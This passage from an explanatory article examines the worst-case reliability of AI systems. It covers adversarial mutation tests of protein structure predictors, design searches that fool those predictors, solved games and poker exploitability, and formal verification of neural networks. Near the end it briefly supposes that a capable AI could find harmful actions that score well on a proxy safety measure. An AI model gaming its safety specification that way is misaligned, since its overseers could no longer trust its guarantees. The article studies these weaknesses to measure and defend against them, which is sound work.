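Changing the ligand instead of the protein gave more mixed results. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds. Masters and colleagues blocked these bonds by adding methyl groups to the sugar one at a time, which also made it bulkier. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket but kept it nearby, while Boltz-1's predictions were the slowest to change.

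Chai-1 predicted that the sugar would leave the binding site after a single methyl group was added. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but their own simulations suggest that one methyl group is usually not enough. In those simulations, the sugar had an 81% chance of staying bound with one methyl group, 6% with two and 0% with three.

They also replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positive pocket of CDK2 should repel. In the simulations, none of these molecules ever took up ATP's original pose. All four models hardly moved the molecule when its net charge was +1. At +3, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, but the other two still hardly moved it.

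### Changing up to 70% of a protein

Feldman and colleagues altered whole proteins rather than binding sites. They chose 100 single chains and 100 complexes whose structures were released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. Half of each group had no recognisable relatives in the training data.

They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of the amino acids in each protein, keeping the earlier changes at each step. They picked replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large polar amino acid for a small water-repelling one. They made amino acids near the middle of the chain up to ten times as likely to change as those at the ends, because the middle is more likely to be in the protein's core. Choosing buried amino acids directly gave nearly the same results.

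After 40% of the amino acids had changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins, meaning a TM-score of at least 0.5 against its original prediction. More than 40% of complexes also kept their predicted fold. The results were similar for proteins with and without relatives in the training data. The predicted folds of single chains largely collapsed only when 70% of the amino acids had changed. The predicted contacts between chains were far more sensitive, and about half no longer matched the original prediction by the time 20% of the amino acids had changed.

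Deleting amino acids usually does more damage than replacing them, because it shifts all the amino acids that follow. But the great majority of single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold after losing 10% of their amino acids.

AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as more amino acids were replaced. Users commonly treat an overall ranking score above 0.6 as high confidence. The average score was 0.73 with 5% of amino acids replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and it dropped below 0.6 only at 40%. Deletions lowered it faster, from 0.76 at 1% to 0.60 at 5% and 0.48 at 10%. A user would therefore get some warning about a badly damaged protein, but often not about one with a fifth of its amino acids replaced.

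The score also partly tracks how familiar a structure is. For single chains, it had a correlation of 0.39 with the similarity between the protein's real structure and the closest structure available before the training cutoff. Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that the score measures familiarity more than quality. The correlation alone can't establish that, because predictions of familiar structures may be more accurate.

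They also tested 15 fold-switching proteins, concentrating the changes on positions known to be involved in switching. AlphaFold 3's predictions again changed little, with an average TM-score of 0.63 against the originals before the 40% level. This test is less decisive than it sounds because, although the positions came from earlier experiments, the replacements seem to have followed the same general scheme as before, so nobody knows which fold, if any, the altered proteins would adopt.

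ESMFold, which is built on a language model of protein sequences, predicts structure from the protein's own sequence without an alignment of related ones. Its predictions changed much more than AlphaFold 3's when amino acids were replaced. The predicted folds changed sharply as replacements rose from 20% to 40% of the sequence. In one protein with 40% of its amino acids replaced, the TM-score against the original prediction was 0.29 for ESMFold and 0.75 for AlphaFold 3. The two models responded more similarly to deletions. ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and Feldman and colleagues note that its larger changes are not necessarily correct.

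### Five altered amino acids and a very different structure

Earlier studies had looked for the opposite failure. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, searched for changes that should barely matter in nature but greatly alter the prediction. They measured the size of a change with BLOSUM62, a table *B* that scores how readily amino acids replace one another in related natural proteins. The distance between an original sequence *s* and an altered sequence *s*′ is

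$$D(s,s')=\sum_i\left(B_{s_i s_i}-B_{s_i s'_i}\right)$$

An unchanged amino acid adds nothing to the distance between the original and altered sequences, and an unusual replacement adds more than a common one. The team allowed a total distance of 20, and their examples changed only five amino acids.

In ten proteins, these changes moved the predictions of RoseTTAFold, an earlier relative of RoseTTAFold All-Atom, by 0.1 Å to 34.2 Å. Before the changes, the prediction that moved most was 37 Å from the measured structure, and the two that moved least were within 1.3 Å of theirs. Across the eight proteins with measured structures, the movement had a correlation of 0.917 with the original error. A large movement can therefore warn users that a prediction may be wrong, even when they do not know the true structure. Eight proteins are too few to show that this test works better than existing accuracy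 estimators, one of which had a correlation of 0.869.

In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023) ran a similar search on AlphaFold 2, using 111 human and viral proteins linked to COVID-19. For each protein, they tried 20 random sets of at most five changes and kept the set that moved the prediction most. The predictions moved by about 15 Å on average, while the confidence scores hardly changed. In one protein with an average confidence of 93.7, the prediction moved by 7.1 Å and the confidence fell only to 93.2.

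It is unclear how much of this movement the changes caused. A flexible tail or hinge can take a different position each time AlphaFold runs, which produces a large RMSD even if every rigid part is correct. Repeating the prediction for the unaltered sequence would measure this effect, but the main text describes no such control. The predictions for some of the proteins also had low confidence before the changes.

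On the other hand, the search was very limited. A chain of 300 amino acids has about 5 × 10¹⁶ variants with exactly five changes, before applying the similarity limit, and Alkhouri and colleagues tried 20 per protein. A more thorough search would probably find larger movements. They also proved that finding such changes is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But their proof uses a specially constructed network and doesn't show that AlphaFold itself is hard to attack.

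### Responding too little and too much

When a sequence is altered, a predictor can miss a real change in structure or predict a change that doesn't occur. Fixing one of these failures can worsen the other. Training a model to give similar structures for similar sequences would make its predictions more stable under harmless changes, but it could also make the model even less sensitive to a single harmful mutation.

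The results of Feldman and colleagues are compatible with the earlier searches, because they describe typical behaviour across many proteins, while Alkhouri and colleagues reported the worst of 20 attempts on each. The searches also used older models than AlphaFold 3. A single model can respond too little to one change and too much to another. Chai-1 still placed ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine, but moved glucose out of the pocket after one methyl group was added.

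A simple stability test can therefore mislead. If a user alters a few amino acids and gets the same structure, the prediction may be reliable, or the model may be insensitive to the changes. Jha and colleagues' warning sign works only for models whose predictions tend to change too much.

### Objections to the mutation tests

Feldman and colleagues compared most of AlphaFold 3's predictions for altered proteins with its predictions for the original proteins, not with experimental structures. If the original prediction was wrong, a similar prediction for the altered protein is weak evidence about whether the model captures the effects of mutations. They reply that they were testing whether predictions change at all under severe damage, which requires the model's original prediction as a baseline. They also repeated the comparison using measured structures of the original proteins and found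 a similar trend. They acknowledge that neither comparison includes a measured structure of an altered protein.

Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, filled much of that gap for small changes. They collected 6,967 pairs of natural and mutant proteins that differ by one amino acid and have crystal structures for both. Since even identical proteins vary between crystals, they required at least five structures of each natural protein and calculated

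$$\tilde D=\frac{\text{average local difference between mutant and natural structures}}{\text{average local difference among natural structures}}$$

A value near 1 means the mutation had no visible effect beyond ordinary variation. Many mutations had values near 1, and the average at the mutated position was about 2.

AlphaFold 3's predicted structural changes at the mutated position had a correlation of about 0.55 with the measured changes. For the most disruptive mutations, the correlation was only about 0.2. Keeping only predictions with a pLDDT confidence score of at least 90 didn't help, and Boltz-2 had the same problem. AlphaFold 3 did even worse on mutants whose exact sequence was not in its training data.

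Correlations often fall when the data cover only part of the range, so some of the drop from 0.55 to 0.2 could be a statistical effect. But the change in the protein's water-accessible surface area kept a correlation of about 0.6 in the same subset, which suggests that the narrower range alone doesn't explain AlphaFold 3's poor result. Liu and colleagues had to calculate that change from the measured mutant structure, so it can't replace a prediction.

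Another objection is that natural proteins can differ greatly in sequence and still share a fold. Jha and colleagues cite the finding that when two natural proteins share half their sequence, their structures usually match to within about 1 Å. By that standard, a prediction that keeps the fold after 40% of the amino acids change looks right. Feldman and colleagues answer that evolution removes changes that destroy a protein, whereas they deliberately chose destructive ones. They consider it highly unlikely that tolerance of these changes explains the results for 200 proteins with 20% or more of their amino acids replaced, though a few proteins might tolerate a few of the changes.

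Their answer is convincing about the chemistry, but the objection still helps explain the behaviour. A model trained on natural proteins could do very well by assuming that similar sequences have similar folds. That assumption fails mainly on sequences that evolution would have eliminated, which almost never appear in the training data.

One objection is that the tests are unfair because AlphaFold 3 never trained on mutants that fail to fold. Feldman and colleagues agree that this gap in training may be a cause, and suggest adding unstable and misfolded proteins to the training data. Another possible cause is the alignment of related sequences, which still describes the original fold after the protein has changed. When they rebuilt the alignments for the altered sequences, AlphaFold 3 changed its predictions slightly less than before. This rules out outdated alignments as the source of the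 effect, but the alignments could still be a cause, since a new search may find many of the same relatives.

Even if these inputs are an unfair test of the model, they can be a fair test of how people use it, because someone who asks AlphaFold 3 what a harmful mutation does to a protein is supplying the same kind of input. Liu and colleagues' data can't be used to determine what happens in the worst cases, because a protein that fails to fold generally doesn't form a crystal. Such a protein has no correct structure to predict, and the most useful output would be a low confidence score.

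### How protein design creates an adversary

Protein design can fool a structure predictor even when the designer isn't trying to. Designers often want a binder, a new protein or peptide that attaches to a chosen target. One popular method, BindCraft, repeatedly adjusts a binder's sequence using AlphaFold 2's gradients, which show how changes to the sequence would alter the model's output. In *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, researchers used BindCraft and ranked the designs by the model's confidence in the contact with the target.

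The search favours any sequence that scores well, whether it binds or the predictor is wrong about it. Suppose that one in 10,000 randomly chosen sequences binds, and a predictor accepts 90% of binders and 1% of the rest. Fewer than 1% of accepted sequences would then be binders, even though the predictor classifies about 99% of all sequences correctly. Optimisation can do worse than this random screening because it keeps moving towards higher-scoring sequences, whether or not they bind.

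Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025), in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information*, use the term "adversarial designs" for sequences that score well but don't bind. They used AlphaFold 2 to design short peptides against one target protein, with 1,000 rounds of mutation in each run. They then checked the designs with a modified version of AlphaFold-Multimer, a separately trained model for complexes. In the laboratory, 5 of 13 peptides that passed both models' checks bound the target, compared with 2 of 13 that passed AlphaFold 2's but failed AlphaFold-Multimer's.

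That difference is in the expected direction, but a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the second check were useless. Eight peptides failed to bind despite passing both checks, and two bound despite a rejection, so AlphaFold-Multimer was sometimes wrong too. The method still produced a peptide that bound the target about 160 times as tightly as a known binder, so a predictor that often passes bad designs can be very useful if testing them is cheap.

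Perfectly repetitive sequences can cause prediction errors even when they haven't been optimised to do so. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* describes such sequences as possible "adversarial inputs" and warns that designers could place too much trust in similar results. AlphaFold 3 did not make this error, so a new version can remove a particular weakness, though it may have others.

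Feldman and colleagues also argue that if AlphaFold's predicted structure doesn't change when the sequence does, its gradients give design methods no useful information about which changes to make. But their test gave AlphaFold 3 an alignment of natural relatives, which a newly designed binder doesn't have. Li and colleagues report that without an alignment for the binder, small changes to its sequence can greatly affect AlphaFold 2's predictions. The insensitivity that Feldman and colleagues found may therefore be a smaller problem for new binders than for redesigned natural proteins.

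### Checking designs against something else

Some published success rates come from predictors rather than experiments. *AlphaDesign* describes a design method based on AlphaFold and reports that 39.1% of designed binders with 50 amino acids met the usual computational criteria for success, while 6% met stricter limits. AlphaFold both guided and scored the designs, so neither figure measures how many would bind in a laboratory.

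A high score can also mislead when it measures a different property from the one that matters. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examines designed proteins that failed as binders for SARS-CoV-2. AlphaFold 2 had given them average pLDDT scores of 90 to 93, about the same as ten working binders. Those scores measured confidence in how each protein would fold by itself, and the predicted folds may well have been correct.

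Confidence scores carry some information about binding. The developers of the design program *BAGEL* say that the available data link high confidence to more successful designs, especially for binders, but that nobody has yet tested this on a large scale for designed proteins. Lu and Huang describe a 2025 analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designed binders, in which Overath and colleagues found that many designs with high AlphaFold 3 scores did not bind. Combining predictor scores with physics-based measures, which estimate the forces between atoms, separated working designs from failures better than predictor scores alone.

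Another common check is to use a second predictor, which helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In the example above, a second predictor with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the share of real binders among approved sequences from under 1% to about 45%. If it instead approved 10% of the sequences that the first had wrongly approved, the share would be only about 7%. Predictors trained on the same public structures probably share some mistakes, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

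Newer predictors can still help. In *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, one designed antibody fragment attached to the right part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold 3, released after the design work, correctly predicted the orientation found by experiment, so filtering with it would have rejected the design. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold, which responds differently to mutations, and adding tools trained on measured protein stability.

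Laboratory tests are the most independent check, and they are becoming faster. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports on a competition to design binders that help immune cells recognise CD20, a protein on the surface of some human cells. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (about 6%) worked in the first screen, and teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The organisers then found features that would have nearly doubled the success rate if used as a filter. They found these features in the same results, so the improvement may be smaller for new designs.

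Lu and Huang recommend using laboratory results, including failures, to update the design models. One recent method they describe can measure, in three days, how tightly 18,000 protein variants bind. Such data would give a model examples of the sequences it wrongly approves, much as adversarial training gave KataGo examples of rings. The Go results suggest that designers would need to keep testing after each update, because the next search may find a different kind of sequence that the model gets wrong.

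## Proof and exhaustive computation

Random games, trained attackers and altered proteins all test some inputs and leave the rest unexamined. A certificate covers every input in a stated set *X*. If *s*(*f*, *x*) is again the score of system *f* on input *x*, a certificate establishes that

$$s(f,x)\ge c\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

so worst-case performance over *X* is at least *c*. A program with a certificate that it never loses can't have a hidden nine-move losing line, however rarely that line would turn up in self-play.

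### Solving checkers

Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). The project took 18 years, including a pause from 1996 to 2001 because the problem was too hard for the computers of the time.

"Solved" has three standard meanings. A game is ultra-weakly solved if people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if they also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. It is strongly solved if they know the result of every position, which Romein and Bal computed for awari. Checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is weakly solved.

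A weak solution can ignore most of those positions. To prove that Black can at least draw, the team needed only one good move in each position where it was Black's turn, but had to answer every legal move by White. If players choose among *b* moves each turn and a game lasts *d* turns, the full tree has about *b*^*d* positions, but in the best case the proof needs only about *b*^(*d*/2). Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that their proof involved about 10¹⁴ positions in the forward search, or one in five million of the total.

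The Chinook team computed the result of every checkers position with ten or fewer pieces by working backwards from the end of the game. They also searched forwards from the opening, using a managing program that stored the proof so far as a tree and chose which unresolved positions to examine next. Chinook, the team's champion checkers program, examined each one for about 15 seconds. If it couldn't settle the position, another program searched for a proof for 100 seconds. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so most lines soon reach ten pieces, where the team had already computed the result.

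In the checkers proof, Chinook's estimates of who was ahead affected only the order of the work. The program managing the proof began by treating large estimated advantages as wins, then raised the threshold step by step until it had replaced every assumption with a proof. Errors in Chinook's estimates could therefore slow the work but couldn't make the final result wrong. Errors in the estimates of KataGo's network can lead it to choose a bad move, because KataGo relies on those estimates wherever its search stops.

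### Building and checking endgame tables

The backward computation is called retrograde analysis, and chess tablebases use the same idea. The builder lists every position with a given number of pieces and marks those where the side to move has already lost. It then applies two rules repeatedly:

- A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

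When neither rule can classify any more positions, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the builder starts with the smallest tables and works up.

The checkers tables contain 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. Computing the tables for up to eight pieces took seven years when the team began in 1989, but only a month when it restarted in 2001.

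One way to check a finished table is to compare every entry with the entries one move later. This finds many errors but can miss some in positions that form a loop. Suppose that position A's only move leads to position B, and B's only move leads back to A. The game would repeat forever, so both are draws. If the table lists A as a win and B as a loss, both entries still satisfy the rules above. A table that also records the number of moves to the end of the game avoids this problem, because that number must fall with every move, which is impossible around a loop. The checkers tables record only wins, losses and draws, so they need a further check, such as a separate computation by different software.

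Schaeffer and colleagues report consistency checks throughout the project and independent verification of some computations. They also compared the main lines of play with published human analysis and found errors only in the human analysis. They argue that a remaining error would probably not matter, since a wrong result 40 moves into the game is very unlikely to change the result at the start.

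That argument is convincing for isolated accidents, such as a corrupted file. It is weaker for a software bug that makes the program misjudge a whole class of positions, because this could affect many branches at once. For example, standard search methods sometimes record a false draw. Some draws depend on repeated positions, so the correct result for a position can depend on how the players reached it. The team developed a new algorithm to prevent this error.

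### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The game has about 10²⁸ possible positions, far more than checkers. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that Othello is also a draw with perfect play.

Takizawa first used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the result of each of the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares. If the estimates were right, 2,587 of these positions were enough to prove that Othello is a draw with perfect play. Proving those estimates required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, during which Edax examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single three-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years to do this.

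Much of this computation went into positions that already looked won or lost. Some took surprisingly long to solve, and Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation has large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is a similar kind of error. In Othello, such errors only added computing time, because a proof can't skip a position just because one side seems far ahead.

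The resulting player looks up its moves until 36 squares are empty and then uses Edax to search to the end of the game. It always wins or draws, so its exploitability is zero. But it isn't guaranteed to punish an opponent's blunder, and neither is a player that follows the checkers proof. An ordinary strong program might therefore win more games against weak players, even though it could lose to a perfect player.

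Takizawa acknowledges that hardware errors are possible, but ran most of the computation on computers with memory that detects and corrects errors. The programs are public, so anyone can repeat a suspicious calculation. Repeating it with the same program would reveal a hardware error but not a bug in Edax.

### Exact exploitability in poker

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and a good strategy has to vary its actions unpredictably. The strategy's worst case is therefore an average loss rather than a single lost game. This loss is measured in milli-big-blinds (mbb). The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards, and one mbb is a thousandth of it.

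*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) studied a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The program improved by playing against itself while tracking its regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done by taking that action more often. It then chose actions in proportion to their regret. In this version, regret never fell below zero, so an action that had long looked bad could be chosen again as soon as it became useful. Unlike in KataGo's self-play, each round covered the entire game, including situations that the current strategy would never reach. The program completed 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days on 200 computers.

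The team then calculated exactly how much the program could lose to the best possible opponent, one who knows its strategy but not its cards. For every sequence of bets and shared cards, they computed how likely the program is to hold each hand. Working backward from the end of the game, they then found the opponent's best action with each possible hand. Researchers had long thought this calculation was infeasible for a game of this size. The team checked their code on small games and against separate calculations for simple strategies.

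The program's exploitability was 0.986 mbb per game. To show how small this is, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about five big blinds. For this person to have only a 5% chance of finishing behind through bad luck, their average profit per game would have to be at least

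$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds}$$

or about 1.05 mbb. The program's exploitability is below that, so the team calls the game "essentially weakly solved".

The calculation also shows that the program, as the dealer, wins at least 87.7 mbb per game on average against any opponent, and that no dealer can average more than 89.7 mbb per game against it. The value of being the dealer is therefore between those figures.

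### Strong poker programs without a bound

No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size. The two-player competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody can repeat the exact calculation. The best programs of the mid-2010s solved a much smaller game. They grouped similar hands, considered only a few bet sizes, and treated each real bet as the nearest size in the smaller game.

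Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four of these programs with a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker can ask the program how it would play each possible hand *h*. After the program takes action *a*, the attacker updates the probability π(*h*) of each hand by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(h)\propto\pi(h)\,\sigma(a\mid h)$$

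where σ(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the program would take that action with hand *h*. The attacker then chooses the action with the highest expected profit, assuming that neither player will raise again.

The table shows the attacker's highest average winnings among the settings tested, with 95% confidence ranges.

| Program | Loss to the attacker, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 ± 152 |
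| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand, because they lose the big blind in half the hands and a compulsory bet half that size in the others. All four programs could lose at least four times as much. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although the attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

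These losses are lower bounds on exploitability because the attacker looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, it won 34,000 mbb per hand when it could bet in every round, but a best response would win about 50,000.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An exact calculation showed that an opponent limited to the same actions could win no more than 90 mbb per hand. An attacker who could choose from 56 bet sizes won 2,403 mbb per hand. The bound was correct for the smaller game but did not hold against an opponent who could bet other amounts.

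### Bounding a neural network's output

No known method can search all of Go or chess, but researchers can prove narrower statements about neural networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the usual problem. Given a network Φ, a continuous set of inputs *X* and a set of forbidden outputs *S*, a verifier tries to prove that

$$\Phi(x)\notin S\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

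The simplest method follows a range of values through the network. For example, if both pixels of a two-pixel image have a brightness of 0.5 and each can change by up to 0.1, their values *x*₁ and *x*₂ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network in this example has one layer of two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It gives the correct label if its output *y* is positive.

| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
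|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| *h*₁ = max(0, *z*₁) | 0 | 0.2 |
| *z*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| *h*₂ = max(0, *z*₂) | 0 | 0.2 |
| *y* = 0.3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ | 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.3 |

The lowest value of *y* is negative, so the interval method can't prove that the label is always correct. But *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't both be 0.2, because that would require each pixel to be brighter than the other. The method doesn't account for this because it treats the two units as unrelated.

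Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at least 0.1. The other case gives the same bound, so the label is correct for every allowed image. A network with many ReLU units can require an enormous number of cases, since each uncertain unit may double the number. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning that they fail to prove some true statements, but if they work as intended, they never approve a false one.

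Another improvement is to track how quantities depend on each other. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes, which represent a set of values as a centre plus variable multiples of several fixed directions. In the example above, *x*₁ would be 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and *x*₂ would be 0.5 + 0.1ε₂, with each ε between −1 and 1. This preserves the relation *z*₂ = −*z*₁, which separate intervals lose.

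### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks, because it only needs to run them. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. The certificate applies to the resulting "smoothed" classifier rather than to the original network.

Suppose that the noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability *p*. Moving the image a short distance only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so *p* can't fall very far. If the change has length *r*, the new probability is at least

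$$\Phi_N\!\left(\Phi_N^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ_N is the cumulative normal distribution. "Cat" remains the majority answer as long as this is above one half, which holds for any change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi_N^{-1}(p)$$

The user has to estimate *p* by sampling. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", the zero-failure calculation used earlier for unbeaten Go programs gives *p* ≥ 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, *R* is then about 0.62. If it labelled all of 100,000 copies "cat", *R* would rise only to 0.95.

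In a 32-by-32-pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.62 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by 0.011, less than three steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Adding more noise can extend certification to larger changes, but makes the images harder to recognise.

### The scale of network verification in 2026

The best recent overview of neural network verification comes from an annual competition in which tools must prove statements about given networks or find counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The most successful ones combined bounds on the network's output with splitting into cases, and ran on graphics processors.

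Many of the statements concern small changes to an image. The organisers report both ordinary and certified accuracy for one set of networks trained to be easy to certify. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer after every allowed change. The results below are for the standard-sized networks.

| Image collection | Maximum change to each value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
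|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image and still timed out on 6.6% of the images in the top row. Certified accuracy covers the worst case around each test image, but the 66% is an average over the test images.

Other statements concern practical systems:

- **Aircraft:** the outputs of a small collision-avoidance network, with five inputs and 13,000 parameters, stay within stated limits.
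- **Databases:** when the correct estimate should rise, the network's estimate rises too.
- **Power grids:** a network's predictions violate physical constraints by no more than a set amount.

Most of the networks in the competition are small by current standards. Its vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it let only one pixel change. Researchers have also certified parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but not for the text the model produces.

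The number of possible inputs also limits exhaustive checking of models that take text or protein sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which treats a language model as a black box may have to try every text up to the chosen length. This quickly becomes impossible as the length grows, unless the allowed texts follow a simple pattern. The same limit applies to protein structure predictors, since there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids.

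### Errors in the verifiers

It is easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but harder to check a claim that none exists. In VNN-COMP 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved 2,637 and gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. These figures don't show how many false proofs there were, but they are enough to show that a verifier's answers need checking. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goals include requiring tools to produce proofs that others can check.

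Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round at each step, and different software can round differently. In the competition, a counterexample very close to the boundary could therefore be valid on one system and invalid on another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that existing techniques can't certify that the software itself is free of faults, and provides 912 test problems that include rounding. The largest network in these problems has 170,000 parameters.

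### Deciding what to prove

A proof of reliability requires an exact definition of success. Go has one because its rules determine who won, but the claim that KataGo never loses from an even start is almost certainly false. A more reasonable standard is Tseng and colleagues' human-robustness, which requires that a program make no losing blunders a person would avoid. However, nobody has formally defined what a person would do, so this standard is too vague to prove.

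For images, researchers usually require the label to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This requirement is exact, but it is only a rough substitute for recognising objects correctly. It doesn't cover a cat photographed from a different angle, and a network can satisfy it while labelling a cat photo and every altered version of it "dog". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such requirements "properties" rather than "specifications".

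Sometimes the definition of success depends on another network. In one VNN-COMP 2026 problem, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. The verifier has to prove that the distance in the picture is right, but a second network measures that distance. If both networks make the same mistake, the proof can succeed even though the picture is wrong.

Proteins are harder still, because no formula gives the correct structure of a protein in a living cell, where it may move, bind to other molecules or switch between folds. Some narrower requirements are easy to state, such as that no two atoms overlap, or that changing one amino acid never moves the predicted structure by more than 1 Å. A protein with 300 amino acids has only 5,700 variants with one amino acid changed, so a researcher could check the second requirement completely for that protein by trying them all. But meeting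 it would not show that the predictions are correct, since a predictor that ignored every mutation would also pass.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certificates for AI systems that act in the real world. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a system that could cause great harm. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

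The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the lower bound on the probability of making no errors is 99.9% after 1,000 steps but 37% after a million. The true probability could be much higher, but the proof wouldn't establish that.

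Specifications are also difficult to write. For example, a developer might want to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system might find harmful actions that score well on it. Protein designers have the same problem when a search finds sequences that have high confidence scores but don't bind.

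Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal description of what the system should do. They suggest starting with easier cases, such as a machine that provably can't make DNA for certain known pathogens. In their view, any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible.

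That last argument is only partly convincing. To carry out a plan, a system needs to predict what that plan will do, and it can correct mistakes along the way, but a safety guarantee has to cover every action the system might take. A model could be good enough for carrying out plans and still miss a rare side effect that matters for the guarantee.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Adding a world model doesn't remove the main difficulty, the speaker says, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, so "you've just moved it around a bit". The speaker also criticises a related proposal that DNA-synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, because biologists don't know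 enough about the human body to define "safe" for an arbitrary sequence. This objection is much weaker against a machine that only has to refuse a fixed list of known pathogens, although such a machine wouldn't protect against new ones.

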